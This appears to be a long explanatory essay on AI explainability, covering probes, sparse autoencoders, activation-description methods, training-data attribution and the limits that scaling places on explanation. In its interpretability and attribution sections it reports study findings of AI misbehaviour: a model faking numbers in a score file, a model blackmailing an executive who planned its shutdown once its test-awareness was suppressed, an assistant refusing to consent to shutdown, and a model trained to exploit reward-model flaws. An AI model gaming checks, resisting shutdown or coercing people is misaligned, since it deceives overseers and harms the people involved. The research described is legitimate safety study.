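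Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached that view partly through an experiment on harmful requests, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described in March 2025 in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They compared SAE features with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to activations from labelled examples. The probe recognised harmful requests almost perfectly, including kinds missing from its training data. Detectors built from a few SAE features did clearly worse on those unfamiliar kinds, and the team made SAEs a lower priority.

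*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Nanda, Engels and colleagues in December 2025, explains their team's wider move from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on specific safety problems, where they could measure progress and use the simplest method that worked. This is a sensible way to make models safer, but it changes what users can expect. A probe can flag a request as probably harmful even if nobody understands how the model represents harm, and it detects only what researchers have thought to look for.

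Other teams kept the older tools. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still calls SAEs a "valuable tool", and some developers are trying to build models that are interpretable by design. But Anthropic's two main methods of 2026 also don't trace every step. They are designed to show researchers quickly what a model is representing at a given moment.

### Putting activations into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences, where an SAE uses a list of features. The method uses two copies of the model being studied. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for a close match, on the theory that the second copy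 can succeed only if the description contains what the activation contained. After training, the rebuilt activations explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals.

The method helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned a Russian-speaking user long before the model wrote any Russian, and before the user's message mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The explanation was useful because it led to a problem that developers can fix.

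The descriptions also contain many false statements. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), 64% of claims about the theme of a text were true in Anthropic's tests on Opus 4.6, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and try to confirm them by other means.

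These figures cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check. Nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning in the same way, and a good reconstruction is weak evidence that they are true. Before the main training, both copies learn from guesses that Claude writes about what a model might be processing. The critique repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, but in one version told Claude to write false guesses.

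| Claude's initial guesses | Variance explained after training | True claims before the main training | True claims after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The version that began with falsehoods rebuilt the activations almost as well, even though 99.3% of its claims were false. This may be because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly, and that quote carries most of the information needed for the reconstruction. The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, and Anthropic's own versions made far more true claims. But it shows that the training goal alone does not ensure that descriptions are true.

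There is better evidence that some descriptions capture something the model uses. In one test, Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit", the rhyme Claude later wrote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and shifted the model's activation in the direction of the difference between them. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended, to "mouse" or "house". Researchers need this kind of evidence for each description, because a fluent description can be wrong about the model for the same reasons that a chatbot's account of itself can.

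The method also takes a lot of compute. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so describing every token of a 400-token answer would take about 200,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for transcripts of more than about ten thousand tokens.

### The workspace paper

In July 2026, Anthropic published a cheaper way to get readable words out of a model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change in an activation affects the words that the model might write, either next or later on. They average this effect over a thousand prompts, which separates a general tendency to mention a concept from the use that one prompt makes of it. The result for each layer is a table of numbers, J. For an activation h, it gives a score to every token in the vocabulary:

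scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the table the model uses to turn its last activation into scores for the next token, and norm rescales the numbers. The researcher reads the tokens with the highest scores. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects.

The lens often shows words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens partway through the calculation, and when the researchers replaced its pattern with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" across four prompts, and Claude gave the Chinese capital, language, continent and currency.

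The researchers call these patterns a workspace, after a theory about how the human brain shares information between its parts. The patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and hold a few dozen concepts at a time. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

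This is encouraging for explainability because the readable part seems to be the part the model needs for its most complicated reasoning. But the rest of the network also affects the output. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace changed Claude's answer when researchers asked it to name the language of a passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage. A preference for one job applicant's name could work in the same automatic way, in which case the lens might never show it.

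A list of words also leaves a lot to interpretation. During testing, Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system but changed a file of scores instead. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the change and "manipulation" as it typed the false numbers. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the numbers believable, which is a reasonable reading, but the word alone does not establish it. The lens also finds only concepts that fit into a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

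Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own models. The company invited outside comments, and Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team, reproduced some of the findings on an open model.

### Who can use these results

So far, the main users of these methods are developers and the people who audit models before release. They have the parameters, the time and a particular problem to investigate. One such problem is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never blackmailed the executive, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while it was still reading the emails. When the researchers removed the patterns for such words, the model blackmailed the executive in some runs.

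This matters for trust based on results, because a perfect score on that test was partly a product of the test. Descriptions in ordinary language suggest that the problem is common. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that these descriptions contained signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. The percentages are useful for comparing situations but are not exact rates, because the researchers counted a conversation if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test.

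Auditors still miss a lot with these tools. Anthropic researchers secretly trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, which led to habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent then had to find the motive behind these habits without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the ordinary-language descriptions and in under 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help.

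Ordinary users get little from these methods. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, conclude that present methods are still far from explaining everything that language models do. Users can try several of the tools on small open models at Neuronpedia, a public website, but not on a commercial chatbot whose parameters are private. The patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together receives no circuit or description with her answer. She benefits only indirectly, if the developer has found and fixed a fault that would have affected it.

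## Can an answer be traced to the data the model was trained on?

When a chatbot gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the mistake comes from its training rather than the prompt. Finding the circuit responsible would show how the model produced the mistake but not why it has that circuit. A full explanation would also cover the training data, which perhaps includes thousands of pages that mention Sydney with Australia and far fewer that mention Canberra. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) compares explaining a model without its data to explaining a river's course by the motion of the water while ignoring the valley.

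Training-data attribution means estimating which training examples shaped an output. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from finding sources that support the output. The links under a chatbot's answer may support a claim that the model learned somewhere else. Those links can be what a patient needs when checking whether two drugs are safe together, but a developer trying to stop the model from saying "Sydney" needs to know which training data led to that output.

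### How long would it take to read the data?

Sarkar calculated how long people would need to read GPT-3's training data. He assumed that each word is two tokens and that each person reads 350 words a minute for eight hours a day, or 168,000 words a day.

The same calculation is possible for OLMo-2-32B, a 2025 model from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) gives the total as 4,611 billion tokens in about 3.2 billion documents.

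| Step | GPT-3 | OLMo-2-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 490 billion | 4,611 billion |
| Words (tokens ÷ 2) | 245 billion | 2,305.5 billion |
| Words that 1,000 people read in a day | 168 million | 168 million |
| Days needed | 1,458 | 13,723 |
| Years needed | 4.0 | 37.6 |

A thousand people would spend most of their working lives on it. Sarkar's assumption of two tokens per word is cautious, because English text usually has about four tokens for every three words. Using that ratio would raise the second figure to 56 years.

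Problems can stay hidden in data that nobody has checked. Sarkar's example is ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures, which included photographs of real people labelled with slurs. Thousands of researchers built models with it before anyone investigated those labels. Fifty people, each checking one picture every 30 seconds, would have needed nearly 300 working days to go through the whole collection.

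In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned of "documentation debt", in which a developer who collects data first and plans to document it later may end up with a dataset too large to document. Without documentation, people cannot look for the causes of a model's biases or hold anyone responsible for them. Bender and colleagues recommended that developers budget for documentation and collect only as much data as that budget will cover, a standard that few, if any, of today's leading models could have met.

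Their argument is about knowing what a dataset contains. Explaining one answer might take much less reading if software could pick out the few documents that influenced it.

### Influence functions

The most direct test of whether a document mattered is to delete it, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for every document in OLMo-2's data would take 3.2 billion training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate the result from the finished model:

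influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, q is the answer to be explained, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z would change if each parameter rose slightly, and ∇L(q) does the same for the answer. The Hessian, H, describes how the gradient, averaged over the training data, changes as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to parameter changes that raise the average training loss less. The ᵀ means that the matching numbers on the two sides are multiplied and the results added up. An example gets a high score if learning it moves the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

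The score divided by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on q would rise if z had been left out. In a simple example, a model's only parameter is the number of days it predicts a parcel will take. The four parcels in its training data took 1, 2, 3 and 10 days. The loss is half the squared error, so the model learns to predict the average, 4 days.

A new parcel then arrives after 1 day, so the loss is ½ × (4 − 1)² = 4.5. In this model each gradient is the prediction minus the actual time, and H is 1, so the estimate for the ten-day parcel is 3 × 1 × (4 − 10) / 4 = −4.5.

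| Parcel removed from training | Estimated change in loss | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | +2.25 | +3.50 |
| 2 days | +1.50 | +2.22 |
| 3 days | +0.75 | +1.06 |
| 10 days | −4.50 | −4.00 |

The formula correctly identifies the ten-day parcel as the main cause and ranks the others in the right order. The amounts are wrong because the formula assumes a very small change to the data, and removing one parcel in four is a large change.

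Each document is a tiny part of a language model's training data, as the formula assumes. But the formula also assumes that training reached the lowest possible loss and that only one setting of the parameters achieves it, and neither is normally true. The Hessian is also far too large to calculate, with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion parameters, so researchers have to approximate it.

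In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) use scores that estimate how the finished model would shift if it learned a little more from an example while staying close to its current parameters and outputs. They acknowledge that the scores do not predict the result of retraining. The scores may therefore miss an example that changed the course of training early on.

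### What influences larger models

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They typically found that many passages had each contributed a little to an answer, so an accurate explanation of the answer would have to list very many passages. A score of 0.1 means that one more copy of a passage in the training data would make the answer about 11% more likely (e^0.1 ≈ 1.11), and higher scores were rare. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question.

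The kind of passage that most influenced an answer changed with the size of the model. In one of the answers studied, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to "continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this answer but were otherwise largely unrelated. One was about bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, does not want its crew to leave. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert.

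These passages make much more sense as reasons for the answer, so the larger model was easier to explain in this respect. But a reader can no longer confirm the connection by looking for shared words, and it is easy to see a theme in a few passages picked from millions. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) used a different method on a similarly defiant reply from a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2. The method pointed to advice for federal contractors on what to do during a US government shutdown.

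Word order also mattered. Training passages had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A page stating that "Canberra is the capital of Australia" might therefore do little to help a model complete "The capital of Australia is".

Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training data. They also studied models that had only been pretrained, while the assistant that wrote the answers was larger and had been trained further. Their results suggest where the assistant could have learned to talk about wanting to exist, but not why it did so in that conversation.

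### Why more data makes tracing harder

Removing one document at a time fails for the same reason as removing one word at a time from a prompt. If a model learned a fact from two identical pages, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both get a score of zero. The problem is much larger with training data, because a prompt has a few hundred words and a training set may repeat a common fact on thousands of pages.

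In *Intrinsic Barriers to Explaining Deep Foundation Models*, Tan and Liu (2025) argue that the influence of one training example depends on countless others and on the order in which the model saw them. A later example can overwrite what the model learned from an earlier one. They think calculating the exact contribution of one example to a large model may border on "theoretical impossibility".

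Results on small models suggest that the obstacle is the amount of computation required. *MAGIC* (2025) calculates how the outcome of one particular training run responds to each example, taking into account the order in which the examples appeared. It predicted the effect of removing random parts of the data almost perfectly. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reduces the computation this approach needs when researchers want to explain many outputs, but its largest language model had 92 million parameters. The scores apply only to the run they describe, which is enough for someone asking why this particular chatbot said "Sydney".

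Methods that use less compute get worse as more documents teach the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents taught each fact. They measured recall, the share of those documents that each method ranked at the top. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from about 90% to under 10% for TRAK, a common method, and from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC, the method Grosse and colleagues used.

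Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss function. If a model gives a token the probability p, the usual gradient contains the factor 1 − p. When the model has learned a fact so well that it predicts the key word with 99% probability, that factor is 0.01. The key word then has almost no effect on the document's score, because the contributions of all the other words outweigh it.

They removed the factor by using a different loss, the negative log-odds, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, these two changes raised the recall of a very simple method from 1% to 100%, so some of the damage from repetition can be repaired. The test was easier than real life because each invented function had a unique name, and an ordinary keyword search also found the right documents.

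### How accurate the methods are on ordinary text

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. One reason they give is that a model's parameters can change without its behaviour changing.

A more careful test, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, November 2026), had mixed results. The researchers trained small models on ordinary text, then trained them again without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences were probably the cause, and a good tracing method should rank them highly.

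For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences showed it. For facts, the best results were 35% on one set of training data and 26% on Wikipedia. With one method on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris but not France.

This may be due as much to how models learn as to the methods. A model trained on text that often mentions "Paris" may favour it as an answer even when no single sentence taught it the fact. The retraining results are consistent with this. The Wikipedia model answered correctly on roughly 660 of the facts that its data supported. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that contained both halves of a fact, along with many that contained one, and the retrained model still got about 400 of those 660 right. Those answers may not be traceable to any small set of sentences.

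Dagli and colleagues tested their method, STRIDE, on models with up to 1.38 billion parameters. They compared its predictions with the results of training models on different parts of the pretraining data. The correlation was 0.16 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. This was the highest of the methods they compared, but it is far too weak to tell a user which documents caused an answer.

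The methods now run on much larger models. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compressed the stored gradients enough to search 3.8 million examples from the later training of a model with 70 billion parameters. One version of the index took up about 334 gibibytes and answered a batch of 1,000 queries in under four minutes. At the same rate, an index of 3.2 billion documents would need roughly 300 terabytes, and each batch would take about two days. A large company could manage that. Building the index would take more computation than searching it, because computing a gradient for every document is about as much work as training on all of them once. Li, Le and colleagues have not tested their method on pretraining data.

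Imprecise attribution can still be useful to developers. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues (2025) tried to make a small model less toxic. Deleting the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic outputs reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of all documents reduced it by a third but made the model worse overall. Discouraging the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens instead reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. As in Yu and colleagues' work, the important evidence was in a few words rather than whole documents.

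Different attribution methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. A company in a copyright dispute, for instance, would have a reason to do so.

### Searching for exact matches

Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace, a tool that looks for word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training data. It searches all of OLMo-2-32B's training data, including the data used after pretraining, and takes about 4.5 seconds for a 458-token answer.

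The search is fast because the researchers sorted the data in advance. Their index lists every position in the data, ordered like a dictionary by the text that begins there. Repeatedly halving the list would find any phrase among 4.6 trillion entries in about 42 steps. For each position in the answer, the software finds the longest phrase starting there that also occurs in the data. It keeps the longest and most unusual phrases, about 23 in an answer of that length, and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

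The user sees these phrases highlighted in the answer, next to a list of documents, most relevant first. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the user could open a training document containing those words. There is often a link to the original web page as well. This helps with fact-checking because the user can judge whether the source is reliable and whether the words meant the same thing in context.

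A match does not show that the document caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn users against reading it that way. The model might have written the same phrase without that document, having learned it from hundreds of others. The passage about Hal would appear only if it shared an unusual phrase with the answer. Changing a few words can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that when variables were renamed in longer pieces of code, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first.

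Matches may also be missing from the part of the answer that matters most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on OLMo's answers to moral questions. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. A decision is only a few words long, so the last figure would be small in any case. Even so, the matches would have done little to explain why the model judged an act to be wrong.

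### What developers disclose

Outsiders can use these methods only if they have the training data, and most developers of leading models keep theirs private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition added questions about data and included several companies for the first time. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

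Training data is one of the areas where companies are least transparent. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies tended to score poorly on disclosing how they acquired their data and what it contains, as they had on data in 2023 and 2024. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* calls the entire industry "systemically opaque" about training data and notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

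The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. In the European Commission's template, companies list the types of data they used, such as public datasets, licensed material, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, and give the amount of data in broad ranges. They also list the most heavily scraped websites, normally the top 10% of domain names by volume, though smaller companies can list fewer.

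The summary does not have to name individual pages or works. It might reveal that a model was trained on a particular medical website, which would help a publisher who suspects a company of using its articles. But it could not show a patient whether that website was the reason for the advice the model gave her.

### What open data makes possible

Supporters of open models can reply that the main obstacle to tracing is the secrecy of the training data rather than its size. OLMoTrace takes seconds to search training data that a thousand people could not read in 37 years, and anyone can use it. Researchers can also delete part of an open dataset, retrain a small model and see what changes, as Sindlinger and colleagues did. Companies with private data could run the same kinds of search themselves and let auditors check the results.

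This is a good reply to the reading-time argument, because people can search a dataset that is too large to read. But a search finds only what someone has thought to look for. Anyone who had searched ImageNet for slurs would have found them easily. Software can sort an entire dataset into categories, but someone still has to choose the categories and check how often the software gets them wrong.

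Open data is also less useful for explaining abilities that come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Dagli and colleagues say that extending their method to reinforcement learning is an open problem. If a model learned to fix a type of bug by trying thousands of solutions and getting a score for each, the original documents may explain how it knows the programming language but not why it chose that solution. To trace the choice, researchers would need records of the model's attempts and scores, which a published collection of web pages does not contain.

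## Why might scaling make models harder to explain?

Larger models may be harder to explain because nobody can read all of their training data. Researchers have given four other reasons: explanations have to stay short while models grow, large networks behave in complicated ways, explaining them may take an even larger model, and companies put performance first.

### Three meanings of "worse"

People mean different things when they say that scaling makes explanation harder. They may mean that each new model is harder to explain than the one before it, so that explaining it equally well takes more work, or the same work produces an explanation that leaves out more.

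As models scale, they may gain abilities faster than researchers learn to explain them. Suppose researchers can explain how a model does 20 of the 100 kinds of task it can perform, and how its successor does 100 of 1,000. They can explain five times as many kinds as before, but the number they cannot explain has risen from 80 to 900.

The stakes may also rise even if the model doesn't change. A hospital that has used a chatbot to write its newsletter needs better explanations once it starts asking the chatbot about drug doses.

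Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* that explainability might level off while general ability keeps rising with scale. Amodei gives an example from biology, where AI has become better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but people often find the predicted patterns hard to understand.

### Short explanations of large models

Sarkar describes an explanation as a compressed translation of what a model did. Studies have repeatedly found that too much information overwhelms people and makes an explanation less useful, so explanations cannot keep growing along with models. An explanation that stays the same length while the model grows has to leave out more.

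Zheng and Meister (2024) note in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that English carries only about one bit of information per character, because its letters are so predictable. At five characters per word, a 200-word explanation carries roughly 1,000 bits. People read at 28 to 45 bits per second, so reading it takes about half a minute.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store. They trained models on random sequences, which contain no general patterns, so a model could only memorise them. The amount memorised stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

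| | 1 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bits the model can store | 3.6 billion | 3.6 trillion |
| Bits in a 200-word explanation | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stored bits per bit of explanation | 3.6 million | 3.6 billion |
| Time to read that many bits at 45 per second, without a break | 2.5 years | 2,500 years |

The last column is an extrapolation, because the largest model Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of two to four bits per parameter, which would change the figures by less than half. That change is small compared with the thousandfold difference between the two models.

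Sarkar accepts that pictures can sometimes convey more than text. But pictures probably cannot raise the limit much, since Zheng and Meister estimate that people recognise objects at 30 to 50 bits per second, about the same rate as they read.

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proves that an explanation much simpler than the model it explains must get something wrong. Rao measures the complexity of a model f by K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the same output as f for every input, and treats an explanation g as another program, meant to predict the model's output. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, g must differ from f on at least one input. Otherwise g would match f on every input while being shorter than the shortest program that does so, which is impossible. The theorem guarantees only one mismatch, though, and it might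 involve a prompt that nobody will ever type.

A user who asks about one answer doesn't need a summary of the whole model. If an employer asks why a chatbot chose Anna over another applicant, and the reason was her name, the employer needs to be told that. This explanation is as short for a model with a trillion parameters as for one with a billion. Rao shows that the best explanation of a given length is at least as accurate for a small range of inputs as for all inputs, since an explanation that works for all of them also works within that range.

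Sarkar's own examples support this reply. An employee can explain why she was late by saying her bus was cancelled, even though her brain has trillions of connections. Citing a review of research on human explanation, Sarkar notes that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and pick out a few causes from a very large number.

The reply works less well when many causes each contribute a little, as training passages did in the work by Grosse and colleagues. It also does not help an auditor who wants to know every situation in which a name could affect the model's choice. That question concerns the whole model, so the compression argument still applies if a larger model contains more to explain.

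### Is a larger model always more complex?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity. One of his examples is a 15th-order polynomial, which has 16 adjustable parameters and can draw a curve with up to 14 bends. If the data lie on a straight line and training penalises the terms that produce the bends, the result is a very simple function, a straight line.

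Wilson reports that larger neural networks can take up less memory than smaller ones after compression. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) found this for language models trained on a fixed dataset. The reason is not settled. One suggestion is that a larger network has many more combinations of parameter values that work about equally well, so a compressed copy can record each value less precisely.

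However, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) found that larger models predicted text better but had a larger compressed size. Companies also usually increase the training data along with the parameters, which gives a larger model more to learn. Even a model that compresses to a smaller file is not necessarily easier to understand, just as zipping a book saves space but makes the text unreadable until it is unzipped.

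Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the bolder claim that the abilities that make language models valuable must be the ones that rules cannot capture. Cheng argues that a full explanation of a language model would be a set of readable rules, and so equivalent to an expert system, a kind of program from the 1980s that followed handwritten if-then rules. Because expert systems are weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no such explanation can exist.

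The argument fails because those expert systems contained only the rules that experts could put into words. A set of rules that fully described a language model would perform as well as the model. Cheng replies that the obstacle is how the variables depend on one another, not the number of rules. For example, a skilled cook's best wrist angle depends on how deep the knife is, which depends on how hard he pressed, which depends on the previous angle. But a language model runs on a digital computer, which follows exact instructions and stores every number with limited precision. A complete set of rules for the model therefore already exists, but it is far too long to read, so the obstacle is still length.

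### Size and sensitivity

Tan and Liu think scale itself is a barrier to explanation. A model with a trillion parameters has a practically infinite number of possible internal states, while people have a finite set of concepts to describe them with. The tools researchers use, such as formulas fitted to a model's activations, are also far simpler than the model.

Another barrier to explaining these models is their sensitivity. Many steps in a neural network are non-linear, so the effect of changing one part of the input depends on the rest. A slight rewording can therefore produce a very different answer, whereas methods such as SHAP and LIME usually give one fixed explanation for one input. Retraining a network on the same data from a different random start can also produce different internal representations, so an explanation of one model may not apply to another.

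More layers could make this worse. If each layer enlarged a small difference by 10%, the difference would be 21 times as large after 32 layers and nearly 14,000 times as large after 100. Real layers can also shrink differences, so only measurements can show whether sensitivity grows with size. Small systems can be sensitive too. Sarkar mentions the three-body problem in physics, which has no general formula for how three objects move under one another's gravity. Physicists know the system's laws exactly, but a small change in where the objects start can completely change where they end up.

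Large systems can also have simple patterns at a higher level. A glass of water contains roughly eight million billion billion molecules, but engineers can model how it flows with the Navier–Stokes equations, without tracking each molecule. The large number of molecules helps, because random differences between them average out.

There is less reason to expect the details of a neural network to average out as they do in water, because water molecules are interchangeable, while training gives each parameter its own role. A simple formula can predict a model's loss from its size and amount of training data, but it cannot explain a single answer. The features that led Claude from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" are more useful, because they describe steps that a person can follow without looking at individual parameters.

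Keller and Eisenmann sort explanation methods roughly by three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed. For a pocket calculator, the top level is that it adds numbers, the middle level is the procedure it uses, such as carrying the 1, and the lowest level is the circuits that perform the procedure. Someone can understand the procedure without understanding the circuits.

The patterns that explain a model's behaviour may be harder to find in larger models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that real behaviour involves many circuits affecting one another, which is much harder to understand than one circuit alone. With 1,000 circuits, about 500,000 pairs might interact, and with 10,000, about 50 million might. The review also says it is uncertain whether methods developed on small models will work on the largest ones.

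Zhao and colleagues add that explaining a larger model takes more computation, but so does running it. One test described earlier needed 122,880 extra answers to explain a single answer, so it would take that many times the computation of the original answer for a model of any size. This ratio rises with model size only if larger models need more tests.

### Using a larger model as the explainer

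Researchers could explain a model with a larger model instead of a much simpler tool. Tan and Liu object that this only moves the problem, because people would then need an explanation of the larger model. Cheng raises the same objection, asking "who explains the larger system?", and sees an infinite regress.

People can often test what the explainer produces, so the objection is wrong to assume that they have to trust it. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 and 97 do, no matter who suggested them.

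Researchers can test descriptions of a model's parts in a similar way, although the tests give evidence rather than proof. Suppose a large model labels a feature "mentions of bridges". A researcher collects 20 new passages, each with an even chance of activating the feature, and uses the label to predict which ones will. If she guessed at random, she would get 18 or more right only about once in 5,000 tries. She can also strengthen the feature and see whether the model that contains it starts to write about bridges. She can run both tests without knowing how the large model chose the label. Another model could make the predictions for her, since she only has to compare them with the recorded activations.

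These tests have to measure the right thing. In the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B described earlier, a model rebuilt activations well from descriptions in which 99.3% of the claims were false. Researchers have proposed judging explanations by whether they identify real causes, how well they predict behaviour and whether they hold across models, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* reports no consensus on a standard. A deceptive model could also write labels that are accurate for ordinary passages and wrong for the few that matter. Testing stops the regress for claims with checkable predictions, but it cannot confirm a claim about situations nobody can set up.

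Cheng also argues that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a complex formal system from fully describing itself, so a model cannot explain itself. But the theorem limits what such a system can prove and does not rule out self-description. For example, programmers have written many short programs that print their own complete text.

### Money and priorities

Explanations could fall behind even if large models were technically easy to explain. Sarkar points out that nobody has to explain a model before using it, so methods for explaining a model usually come after it. Those methods take scientists' and programmers' time, and many providers charge for computation. At one cent per answer, the test with 122,880 extra answers would cost more than $1,200. Sarkar expects customers to prefer a cheaper or more capable model to a more explainable one.

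Delays matter more when companies release new models often. Suppose a company releases a model every six months and researchers need 18 months to explain each one. By the time they explain a model, the company has released three newer ones. Users would always depend on a model that nobody has explained, even if each model were no harder to explain than the last.

Sarkar gives no figures for how companies or researchers divide their money, staff or publications between performance and explanation, so his argument rests on incentives. Some incentives favour explanation. Anthropic's researchers improved Claude by using descriptions of activations to find the faulty training data that made it answer in the wrong language. Companies can also change their priorities, for example by making further scaling depend on progress in understanding, as Pachocki proposed.

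However, more money for existing methods may do little to narrow the gap if the main obstacle is a lack of good ones. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further, arguing that years of research into the internal workings of models have failed to provide insight into their behaviour because the field began with a flawed assumption. That is too sweeping, given what researchers learned about Claude's language fault. Researchers could also change the models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that measures of interpretability improved with more computation in models built around human concepts.

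### Would losing the race matter?

Sarkar concludes that explainable AI is probably in a race against model complexity that it may never win. He expects an "explainability crisis", in which people want more explanations than they can get. But he thinks this matters less than it seems, because people use most technology for everyday work in which mistakes do little harm. He cites interviews and diary studies in which users of media recommendations and search suggestions rarely wanted explanations.

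He adds that a model can be useful even if it is unexplained or wrong. Astronomers once predicted the movements of the planets accurately with a theory that put the Earth at the centre. Someone who writes a simple spelling corrector may not mind that it misses technical terms, because she can fix those herself.

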